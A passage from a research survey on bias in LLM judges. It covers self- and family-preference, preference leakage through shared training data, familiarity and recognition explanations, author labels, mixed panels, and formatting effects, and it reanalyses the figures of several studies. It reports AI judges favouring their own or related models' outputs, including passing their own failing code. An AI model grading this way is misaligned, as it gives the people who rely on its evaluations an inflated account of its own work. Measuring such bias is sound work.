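Each judge that gives its own family extra support has to take that support from the other families. The lift therefore includes both the related judge's bonus and the rival judges' deductions, which makes it 4/3 of the bonus measured against the average of all four judges. That bonus is about 5 points.

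### How firm the 6.7 points are

The 95% confidence interval for the overall lift runs from 5.3 to 8.4 points, and each family's lift is significantly above zero. Smaller judges from the same families, run at higher numerical precision on about a third of the prompts, showed a lift of 6.6 points. Across 72 variants of the analysis, the lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Without the Qwen judge, the overall lift falls to 3.7 points.

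Position bias probably lowers the main figure. The judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and those pairs count as ties, which add nothing to the lift. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift is 21.1 points. That is not a better estimate, because leaving out the reversed pairs gives more weight to judges that reverse less often. Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts and Qwen 42.1%.

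It is unclear whether any judge in Awuni and colleagues' study graded its own answers. They state that none did, but they list only two models per family, and both the larger and the smaller models judged the same answers. Unless those answers came from unlisted models, one of the two runs includes ordinary self-preference. The lift appears in both runs, so self-preference alone cannot explain it.

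The study also had two human annotators compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They agreed on 266 pairs (kappa 0.48), and all four judges gave usable verdicts on 248 of these. In a regression on those 248 pairs, the coefficient for a judge and answer sharing a model family was 0.370 without the human verdict and 0.382 when it was included. A coefficient of 0.37 multiplies the odds of a judge supporting an answer by about 1.45. If judges favoured their own family only because its answers were better, one might expect including the human verdict to shrink the coefficient.

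The check could hardly have come out differently, though. All four judges saw every pair, so each answer had exactly one judge from its own family, whether or not people liked the answer. The human verdict is therefore uncorrelated with the family match and cannot explain the judges' preference for their own family. The crossed design, rather than this check, rules out general quality as the cause.

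The Gemma judge gives Gemma's answers 54% support and the other judges give them 46%, but the design doesn't show which figure is closer to what people would prefer. It also can't detect a bias that all four judges share. The extra support judges give their own family doesn't imply that they recognise its writing, because it is closely associated with how predictable the text is to the judge.

### Outcomes that depend on the panel

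Awuni and colleagues also measured how often the choice of judges changes the winner of a comparison. They used a panel with one judge from each family as the reference. When one judge on a panel shares a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differ from the reference.

Family preference does not account for all of these changes. Dropping one family from the balanced panel changes 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes, and using Gemma as the only judge changes 58.3%, mainly because Gemma often picks the first answer. The study gives no figure for a comparable panel without a family match, so the share due to family preference is unknown.

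Even a small bias can matter on a leaderboard. In May 2026, the median gap between adjacent entries in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used ranking, was 1.09 percentage points. The lift of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps, although the lift and the gaps are not directly comparable.

### False passes in rubric grading

Rubric grading might seem less open to favouritism, because the judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions about one answer at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models from five families, each of which served as both judge and candidate. They count false passes, where the judge marks a criterion as met although the answer fails it. Their measure is a ratio:

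false-pass ratio = (share of failed criteria the judge passes in its own answers) / (average share it passes in the answers of unrelated models)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For family preference, the answers of the judge's relatives replace its own in the numerator.

A program produces the gold labels for two of the three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a ban on commas. LiveCodeBench, in the version used here, has 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and the judge must decide whether a program passes each test. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people.

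On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges have a ratio above 1 for their own answers, but only Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen3-235B (1.30) are clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio is higher, at 1.47, but it is based on 7 false passes among 32 failed criteria, and its interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. On LiveCodeBench, ten judges are above 1, and Gemma 3 12B (0.97) and Qwen3-235B (0.83) are below. On HealthBench, five are below 1, including both Llama 4 models (0.71 and 0.80) and both Claude models (0.90 and 0.93), and GPT-5 is highest at 1.54.

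The published ratios for relatives look similar, but they seem to include the judge's own answers, which the definition excludes. GPT-5 has only one relative in the study, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's published family ratio is 11.91, compared with 20.15 for its own code. A separate table shows that GPT-5's false-pass rate is 5.49 times as high on its own code as on gpt-oss-120B's, so the family ratio should be 20.15 / 5.49 = 3.7. Averaging that with the 20.15 for GPT-5's own code gives 11.9, which matches the published figure. On HealthBench, the same calculation gives a family ratio of 1.2 instead of the published 1.37.

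If the other family ratios contain the same error, most judges' corrected ratios are still above 1 on all three benchmarks, though often only slightly. The Llama and Claude judges' ratios remain below 1 on HealthBench.

### A ratio of 20 with 97% accuracy

GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench is consistent with its accuracy of 97% because the two figures cover very different sets of verdicts. GPT-5's own programs failed only 337 tests, and as a judge it wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38%. For unrelated models, it wrongly passed an average of 1.9% of failed tests, which gives the ratio of about 20. The accuracy covers nearly 70,000 verdicts on all 12 models, so the 128 errors lower it by only about 0.2 percentage points.

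A ratio also grows when its denominator is small, which makes careful judges look worse than careless ones:

| Judge | False passes on its own code | False passes on unrelated models' code | Ratio | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 13 |
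| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −1 |

Llama 4 Maverick has a much lower ratio than gpt-oss-120B but a larger excess in percentage points. GPT-5 is highest by either measure.

The ratio also compares results within one judge, so it has a milder form of the problem that made Qwen look more biased than Yi. Every program counted here fails the test according to the gold labels, but the failures may not be equally easy to spot. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests come from programs that the 12 judges found hard to grade, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

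Pombal and colleagues control for difficulty by looking only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model failed. On these tests, GPT-5's false-pass rate for its own code is 5.5 times its rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code (interval 3.1 to 12.8) and 12.3 times its rate for Qwen3-235B's (6.5 to 39.0). The intervals are wide because the comparisons rest on 209 and 247 tests. Difficulty seems to explain a good part of the earlier figure of 20, but not all of it.

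The rest is not necessarily favouritism, because a judge that wrote a buggy program may make the same mistake again when judging it. Roytburg and colleagues controlled for this in mathematics, but the code results have no equivalent control.

### When judges supply the gold label

HealthBench has no program to check its criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family, as the reference. Each judge also votes on its own answers. If it wrongly passes one of them and two other judges agree, the false pass becomes part of the reference and no longer counts as an error.

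When the reference was rebuilt without the judge's own family, the ratio for gpt-oss-120B, which is on the panel, rose from 1.00 to 1.26, so its apparent neutrality came from the reference. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and the other ten judges' ratios changed by at most 0.02. The ratios also depend on the comparison models. With only models of similar quality in the denominator, Claude Haiku 4.5 moves from 0.90 to 1.13 and Qwen3-235B from 1.12 to 0.95. GPT-5 stays well above 1, at 1.38, and Llama 4 Maverick stays at 0.71.

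The bias also shows in the final scores, which run from 0 to 100. With the reference score and each judge's general leniency subtracted, Gemma 3 4B overrates itself by 10.9 points and GPT-5 by 4.6. But Gemma 3 12B underrates itself by 2.1 points, and most of the other judges overrate or underrate themselves by no more than two.

These deviations still depend on the reference score, but it cancels out when judges are compared on the same candidate. The ten judges unrelated to GPT-5 underrate it by 4.8 points on average, so GPT-5 scores itself 9.4 points higher than they do. Part of this gap comes from small judges that underrate strong models. Against the three unrelated judges that agree best with the reference, the gap is about 5 points. Compared with all ten unrelated judges, gpt-oss-120B rates GPT-5 higher by 2.8 points, and GPT-5 rates gpt-oss-120B higher by 0.5 points. On this benchmark,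 GPT-5 favours itself much more than its relative.

Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and slightly stronger for criteria that describe a fault. The estimate for communication is very imprecise, with an interval for the odds ratio from about 1.1 to 38.

### Human labels and control judges

When LLM judges disagree about a model, human labels could in principle show which are right. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve LLM judges then did the same.

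Their measure of self-preference starts with the judge's excess preference for a related model, which is the judge's preference for that model minus the annotators'. It then subtracts the same excess for six control judges from other families. Suppose a GPT judge prefers a GPT model's answers 60% of the time, while the annotators prefer them 50% of the time and the control judges 53%. The GPT judge's excess is 10 points and the controls' is 3, so the GPT judge's self-preference is 7 points.

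The human labels cancel out in this calculation, since (60 − 50) − (53 − 50) is 60 − 53. They affect the result only where judges have usable verdicts on different pairs. This is therefore another comparison between judges on the same answers, and it doesn't show which side people agree with. It does extend the method to newer judges and more languages.

Nine of the 12 combinations of judge and related model have a self-preference between 5.2 and 11.0 points. In two of the 12, the judge grades its own answers. The other ten measure preference for the judge's own model family and average 4.4 points, somewhat below the 6.7 that Awuni and colleagues found. The effect is largest for overall quality and naturalness and smallest for safety, where annotators called 94.6% of pairs a tie.

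The exceptions show that a shared developer is not enough to produce the bias. GPT-4o-mini favours its own answers by 10.0 points but marks GPT-4's answers down by 7.0, while GPT-5 favours the same GPT-4 answers by 11.0. General preferences about length may explain this, because GPT-4's answers are the shortest in the English set, and GPT-4o-mini tends to prefer longer answers while GPT-5 tends to prefer shorter ones. Llama 3.3 70B marks its own answers down by 3.2 points.

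The control judges are another source of uncertainty. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, are small models that often fail to return a usable verdict. If weak controls barely distinguish good answers from bad ones, a competent judge will look biased whenever a model from its own family answers well.

Other studies also find judges that give their own family lower scores. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared large Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges on the answers of smaller models from the same families. Gemma's lift was 3.8%, Llama's 2.6% and Qwen's −2.8%, an average of 1.2%. Qwen 2.5 had a lift of 7.6 points in the study by Awuni and colleagues, so the sign of the lift can depend on the task or version. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) used a broader grouping than family, based on how models produce text. Two of its six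 judges marked down answers from their own kind of model.

### Rankings that survive a change of judge

A judge may favour its own model family without changing a benchmark's conclusions. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often seven models responded unacceptably to 500 prompts involving risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each response from 1 to 5, and a weighted average of their scores determined whether it failed. The weights were chosen to match human labels, and Opus's score had a weight of 70%. The two Claude models tested had the lowest failure rates, 2.3% for Fable 5 and 7.0% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 was next at 21.7%, and GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 58.0%.

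That looks suspicious, so Krishna-Kumar and colleagues recalculated the failure rates with equal weights, without Opus and with each judge alone. The comparisons between models stayed stable, except when Gemini was the only judge. Gemini was also the least stable of the three judges and agreed least with people.

An initial check for family preference looked at whether each judge gave its own family a lower failure rate than the others, and found no strong pattern. But comparing rates within one judge can miss a preference, because GPT-5.4 fails so often that a GPT judge could be lenient with it and still rank it last. In a regression on 7,489 single-judge verdicts that accounts for the strictness of the judge and the model that wrote the response, the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict are multiplied by about 0.70 when the judge and the model are from the same family. For a response with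 a 30% chance of failing, that lowers the chance to about 23%.

The family effect is too small to account for Claude's lead. In the same regression, the gap between Opus and the next-best of the four other models is more than two and a half times as large. The order of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 is less certain, because their failure rates range only from 31.9% to 33.6% and only Gemini has a model from its own family among the judges.

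Judges can also agree on a ranking while giving different scores. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 graded agents built on four models. Both judges produced the same ranking on task accuracy, and the paper reports no consistent family advantage. However, each judge gave its own family's agent a higher task accuracy score than the other judge did. The GPT agent got 0.73 from GPT-5.4 and 0.67 from Gemini, while the Gemini agent got 0.90 from Gemini and 0.85 from GPT-5.4. Both judges gave the Claude agent 0.77. Scores for description quality, the other measure, did not show this pattern.

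### Mixed panels

The usual remedy is a panel of judges from different families. If a panel of five averages its scores, one judge's 10-point bias shifts the average by only 2 points. In a majority vote, that bias can change the result only when the other judges are evenly split.

Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges, one from each model family. On LiveCodeBench, the false-pass ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.2 with GPT-5 as the judge to 4.2 with the panel, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, where the ratios were already small, none of the changes was statistically significant.

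Self-preference explains at most part of the remaining 4.2. Four of the five votes come from judges unrelated to GPT-5, and they too will miss subtle bugs more often than obvious ones. For the same reason, the panel's ratio is only 0.41 for Gemma 3 27B's code and 0.48 for Llama 4 Maverick's, so these low ratios don't mean that the panel is biased against those models. A ratio of 1 is therefore not the right target for a panel.

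The advice on which judges to include in a panel has less support than it appears to. Pombal and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to the judges' accuracy and, to a lesser extent, to family diversity. But the regression behind this claim predicts the average of the judges' individual ratios, not the ratio of the panel's vote. Its coefficient for accuracy is also positive, so panels of more accurate judges have higher average ratios.

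A panel cannot correct errors that its members share. On LiveCodeBench tests that every model failed, where the only correct verdict is a fail, the judges wrongly passed the same programs more often than chance would produce. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their five best judges agreed more with one another (a kappa of 0.46) than with the annotators (0.28). In 8.9% of comparisons, all five judges agreed on a verdict that differed from the annotator's. Some of these may be annotator errors, because only one person labelled each pair. The five judges' majority vote matched the human labels 68.2% of the time, slightly less often than the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro (68.8%).

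*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond voting by training a small neural network to pull each judge's ratings towards the average of ten judges. Before the adjustment, judges' ratings of their own answers differed from the other judges' average by between −21% and +56%. Afterwards the range was −15% to +4%. The network is trained to produce agreement, so the narrower range is weak evidence that the ratings became more accurate. The rise in average correlation with human rankings, from 0.65 to 0.81, is better evidence. Zhang and colleagues warn that a bias shared by most of the judges would remain in the average and could get stronger.

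The choice of judges can also bias a panel's results. If four equally weighted judges each favour their own model family by 6.7 points, a candidate with one judge from its family gains about 1.7 points over a candidate with none, which is more than the median gap in the AlpacaEval top ten. Excluding every judge related to either candidate removes that advantage, but different judges then score different pairs.

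## Why judges favour text like their own

The best way to reduce self-preference and family preference depends on their cause. Researchers have tested four explanations: judges recognise their own text, they favour text that is predictable to them, they share training data with the models they grade, or their judgements change when they are told who the author is. A shared style, passed on through training data, fits the evidence better than recognition does. Telling a judge that it wrote something causes a separate bias.

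### Recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare pairs of news summaries, one written by the judge and the other by another model or a person. The judge had to pick the better summary in one test and its own summary in another. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The fine-tuned models' preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. Control models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same linear trend.

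Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove causation. One concern is that the training taught the models to pick their own summary out of two, and the preference test has the same format, so a model could repeat the choice it learned in training. The control models don't rule this out, because they were trained to count vowels, which gives a model no reason to pick its own text in either test.

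Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the text instead of the model. Five judges answered 2,086 multiple-choice questions about long passages, giving a letter and a short reason. Each judge then compared its own answers with those of the other models. Where its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then picked the correct answer more often and recognised their own text less often. Four additional judges showed the same pattern:

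| Judge | Picks the correct answer over its own wrong one | Recognises its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

These figures are awkward for the recognition account. Mistral hardly ever recognised its own text to begin with, yet it improved the most.

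The swap did not noticeably damage the answers. Human annotators saw no difference in quality in 2,500 comparisons, and the swap affected judges less when the altered answer came from another model. But the swap also makes text less predictable to the model that wrote it, which is why Mahbub and Feng expected it to work, so the result is consistent with familiarity as well as recognition. There may also have been little self-preference to remove, since Roytburg and colleagues' baseline gave an average excess of −2.5 points on the same kind of questions.

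Mahbub and Feng then disguised authorship more thoroughly by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The recognition and familiarity explanations both predict a weaker preference here, but the judges favoured their own wrong answers more than before. Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that when style no longer differs, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. Its own answer contains the option it considers correct, so the preference is partly an ordinary mistake about which option is correct.

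A judge's agreement with an answer could also explain part of the link between recognition and preference. When the judge's own answer was wrong, claiming an answer as its own correlated with preferring it at 0.63. A judge that can't identify its own writing might still guess that it wrote the answer it agrees with.

Style still matters for some judges. Mahbub and Feng paired the other model's correct option with a reason written by the judge, and the judge's wrong option with the other model's reason. The three stronger judges then picked the correct option more often, and the weaker ones picked it less often. In a separate test on code with two judges, restyling each judge's faulty programs without changing their output raised that judge's accuracy or left it unchanged against all six opponents. Judging from the percentages, most of these comparisons probably used no more than a few dozen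 programs.

Pombal and colleagues asked nine open judges whether they had written each output. They calculated the false-pass ratio, which is 1 if there is no self-preference, separately for outputs that a judge identified as its own and those it did not.

| Benchmark | Claimed as its own | Not claimed |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 1.16 | 1.09 |
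| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.01 | 0.78 |

The difference is large for code but within the margin of error on IFEval. It is also only a correlation. A judge may be more willing to claim a program as its own because it already thinks the program is correct.

### Familiarity

A judge could favour its own text without knowing who wrote it, simply because the text is predictable. The standard measure of this is perplexity:

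perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) conclude in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that self-preference exists because models prefer familiar text. They found that judges score low-perplexity text higher than people do, whether or not the judge wrote it. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2.

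Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern for model families. Judges gave the first 400 characters of an answer an average log-probability of −0.69 when the answer came from their own family and −1.38 when it came from another, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

They then added this likelihood to a regression that already accounted for the strength, style and length of the answers. The coefficient for sharing a family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Sharing a family now multiplied the odds of support by 1.12, down from 1.35. The remaining effect is statistically significant.

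Awuni and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean predictability causes 61% of family preference. The main reason is that something else may cause both the predictability and the high rating. Suppose two models learn from similar data to write short lists with a cautious closing line, and to rate such answers highly. Each model will assign high likelihood and good grades to the other's answers. Adding likelihood to the regression will then shrink the family coefficient even if predictability has no effect on the grade.

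Another problem is that predictable text may be better in ways that a judge is right to reward. The percentage also has no simple meaning, because adding a predictor to a logistic regression can change the coefficients of the other predictors even if it is unrelated to them. A direct test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality. Mahbub and Feng's word swap comes close, but it also makes the text harder to recognise.

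Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity fully explains self-preference by sorting all the outputs a judge graded into four groups by perplexity. If it did, self-preference would disappear among equally predictable texts. In the lowest-perplexity group, the false-pass ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on HealthBench (1.01 to 1.06) and 0.94 on IFEval (0.89 to 1.03). Some self-preference therefore remains for code, and a slight one for medical conversations. But the groups are broad, so a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable in the lowest-perplexity group. The other three groups contain too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

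### Shared training data

Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing one. If the existing model, or a relative of it, later serves as the judge, it may favour the new model, its "student". Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this effect and distinguish three ways in which the judge and the model that generated the training data can be related:

- They are the same model.
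- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They used versions of both models without instruction training, because that training might already have introduced another model's style. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the trained copies' answers in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

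The leakage score compares two judges on the same students. Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives the student of model i. For that student, the score is

(W(i, i) − A) / A, where A = (W(i, i) + W(i, j)) / 2,

and the leakage score is the average over the two students. If GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, A is 50% and the score is 20%. For evenly matched students, the score equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points.

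For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depends on how closely the judge is related to the data generator:

| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, the first student, not the judge, wrote all the training data for a second student, and the judge's bias towards the second student was nearly as strong. The judges in the last row were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, so a shared brand name matters much less than a close relationship between the models.

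All the large scores involve Gemini. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen students. The score only measures differences between two judges, so GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences that cancel out.

The score also depends on how the student is trained. It was 23.6% when the large model wrote the answers the student learned from, but 5.2% when the large model only chose between pairs of answers. When the student was not trained on the large model's answers and its prompt contained four example answers, the score was −2.7%. These results suggest that students acquire the bias mainly by imitating the large model's text. In mixed training data, the score rose with the share of answers from the large model, and there was no safe threshold.

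The judges were also poor at identifying their students. Guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o picked its own student's answer 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. A small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the students' answers do carry clear traces of their teachers. The judges favour their own students' answers without being able to identify them, which is the strongest evidence that self-preference doesn't require recognition.

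To find out which traces matter, Li and colleagues had a separate model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the answers. For the GPT and Gemini students, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. For the Llama and Gemini students, it fell from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2% respectively. Surface features therefore explain a good part of the bias, although having one model rewrite every answer may also have made the answers more alike in other ways. *Beyond the Surface* also reports that the style of a response and the judge's post-training data influence self-preference.

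Evidence from real leaderboards is thin. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 as its judge, while LMArena uses human votes. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT outputs, rank an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena, but three related models are too few to show much.

### Author labels

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections of story elements rather than text the models had written. Ten models each chose 20 elements from a list of 200, 30 times. Every judge then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, such as originality and coherence. A classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the selections still had a recognisable pattern.

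Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After controlling for the selections' quality and the judges' severity, the average advantage was 0.18 points. It dropped to 0.003 when Chae and colleagues excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, these two judges gave at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. Another analysis that kept all ten judges also found no significant self-preference on average, but the judges varied a lot.

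For the label test, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's selections with others that it had scored about equally. They told the judge that a selection was either its own or another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, whoever had made the selection. All ten judges scored selections higher with the "own" label. Compared with no label, six raised their scores for "own" selections and lowered them for "other" ones. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" selections, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own" ones.

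The effect was smaller on research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. In an earlier test by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured the text labelled as their own, even when the labels were swapped, on one of two news datasets. Llama 2 showed no clear effect on either.

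### A medical test with names hidden

Labels can't explain the bias when judges show it on unlabelled answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 real questions from US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst. The answers were unnamed and in random order.

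Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank that the other seven judges give an answer minus the rank that its own model gives it. If the others place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it second, the bias is 3. The average was 1.22 places (interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges had a positive value. The ranks below follow from the published win rates:

| Judge | Rank it gives its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Bias |
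|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Ranks are more informative about self-preference here than scores. Terra is a strict judge in general, and it scores its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges do on a 5-point scale. It still ranks them above 93.7% of the competing answers.

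Ansari and colleagues argue that answer quality cancels out because every judge ranks the same answers, but this holds only if the judges are equally good at ranking. A judge that ranked at random would give every answer an average rank of 4.5, so a random Qwen judge would appear to favour Qwen's weak answers by two places or more. If Opus is both the best writer and the most careful judge, it will put its own answers first more consistently than other judges do. The smaller figures for these models could therefore arise without any favouritism.

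This problem can't explain the result for Sol. The other judges place Sol's answers near the middle, where random errors would not move them much in either direction, but Sol places them near the top. Either Sol favours its own answers or it values something that the other judges miss. Physician ratings could help settle this, but the review is not yet complete.

Revealing the models' names on 200 of the questions lowered the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. This seems to conflict with the label study, but the two studies used different labels. Chae and colleagues told a judge that a selection was its own. Ansari and colleagues gave model names, which carry reputations, and a judge may not know which name is its own. Removing the grading criteria also made little difference, with a bias of 1.26 places on 100 questions.

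The bias also appeared in 200 simulated consultations between a physician model and a patient model. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and didn't clearly change with conversation length.

The study's family result points away from self-recognition. Judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues note that this average includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't directly show how judges treat their sibling's. The two published averages do allow an estimate, however. Let s be a judge's advantage for its own answer and t its advantage for its sibling's, both compared with judges from other families. Then

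(s + t) / 2 = 1.27 and s − t/7 = 1.22,

because one of the seven other judges in the main measure is the sibling. This gives s ≈ 1.4 and t ≈ 1.2. On average, then, judges favour their sibling's answers almost as much as their own, as one would expect if they share a style and standards.

### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Models trained on similar data learn similar styles and similar ideas of a good answer, so their text is predictable to one another and scores well. A judge may also sometimes recognise the text, which could add to the preference, but the preference occurs without recognition too. Wataoka and colleagues' stronger claim, that perplexity is the essence of the bias, is harder to defend because a judge can also favour an answer for its content. Labels also change scores even when the text stays the same.

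Each cause calls for a different remedy. The label effect is the easiest to avoid. Prompts should not tell a judge that it wrote the answer, especially when a model reviews and revises its own drafts. But hiding the author does little to reduce the bias that Ansari and colleagues measured in blind judging.

If style or recognition is the cause, rewriting the answers should help, but the results are mixed. The two-word swap raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges. It lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 2.8 points, because that judge also rejected its own correct answers more often. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on human-labelled pairs, with GPT-4 as the judge and answers from models trained on GPT outputs. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points with no remedy, 18.7 after paraphrasing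 and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned before judging. A correction estimated from a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3.

Awuni and colleagues recommend checking for familiarity by recording how predictable each answer is to the judge, which requires access to the judge's token probabilities. A large gap in predictability between answers from models related to the judge and those from unrelated models is a warning sign of bias, but not proof.

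Avoiding bias from shared training data requires a judge unrelated to both the candidate model and the models that wrote the candidate's training data. Developers rarely disclose that data, so a judge from a different developer may still be related to one of them. When a judge prefers a wrong answer because it would give the same answer itself, hiding the author or changing the style won't help. The fix is to provide a correct reference answer or use a different judge that answers the question correctly.

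## Sensitivity to formatting, length and prompt wording

In the preference leakage experiments, judges favoured related models less after another model had rewritten the answers without their original formatting. Presentation can therefore change a verdict, and not only for related models. A judge may react to bold headings or 100 extra words, and it may also change its verdict when only the grading prompt changes. The clearest evidence concerns markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. Length preferences vary more between judges, and rewording the prompt affects open-ended ratings most.

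### What counts as a format effect

A judge shows a format effect when it changes its verdict more often after a change in an answer's presentation, with the content unchanged, than after a repeat of the identical input. For example, if removing the bullet points changes the verdict on 20% of pairs and repeating the identical input changes it on 8%, the format effect is 12 percentage points.

Only an experiment that edits the presentation of answers can directly measure a judge's sensitivity to it. Among natural answers, longer ones often contain more information, and models that write well may also format well, so a correlation between length and winning mixes the effects of presentation and quality. But edits can also change quality, because turning prose into a list can remove the links between its points, and padding can make an answer less clear.

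A judge's preference for certain formatting is sometimes justified, because numbered steps help a cook follow a recipe and a table makes it easier to compare six phones. The preference is a bias to the extent that readers don't share it, so measuring the bias requires human verdicts on the same pairs of answers. It does the most damage when the tidier answer is wrong or unsafe.

### Markdown against plain prose

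*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 questions about mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content once in markdown and once in plain prose. The judges compared the two versions in both orders and could declare a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means markdown always wins.

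For length, the judges compared a short answer (64 words on average) with an expanded version (about 178 words) meant to add no facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The last column shows the same score when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Longer over shorter, with reasoning |
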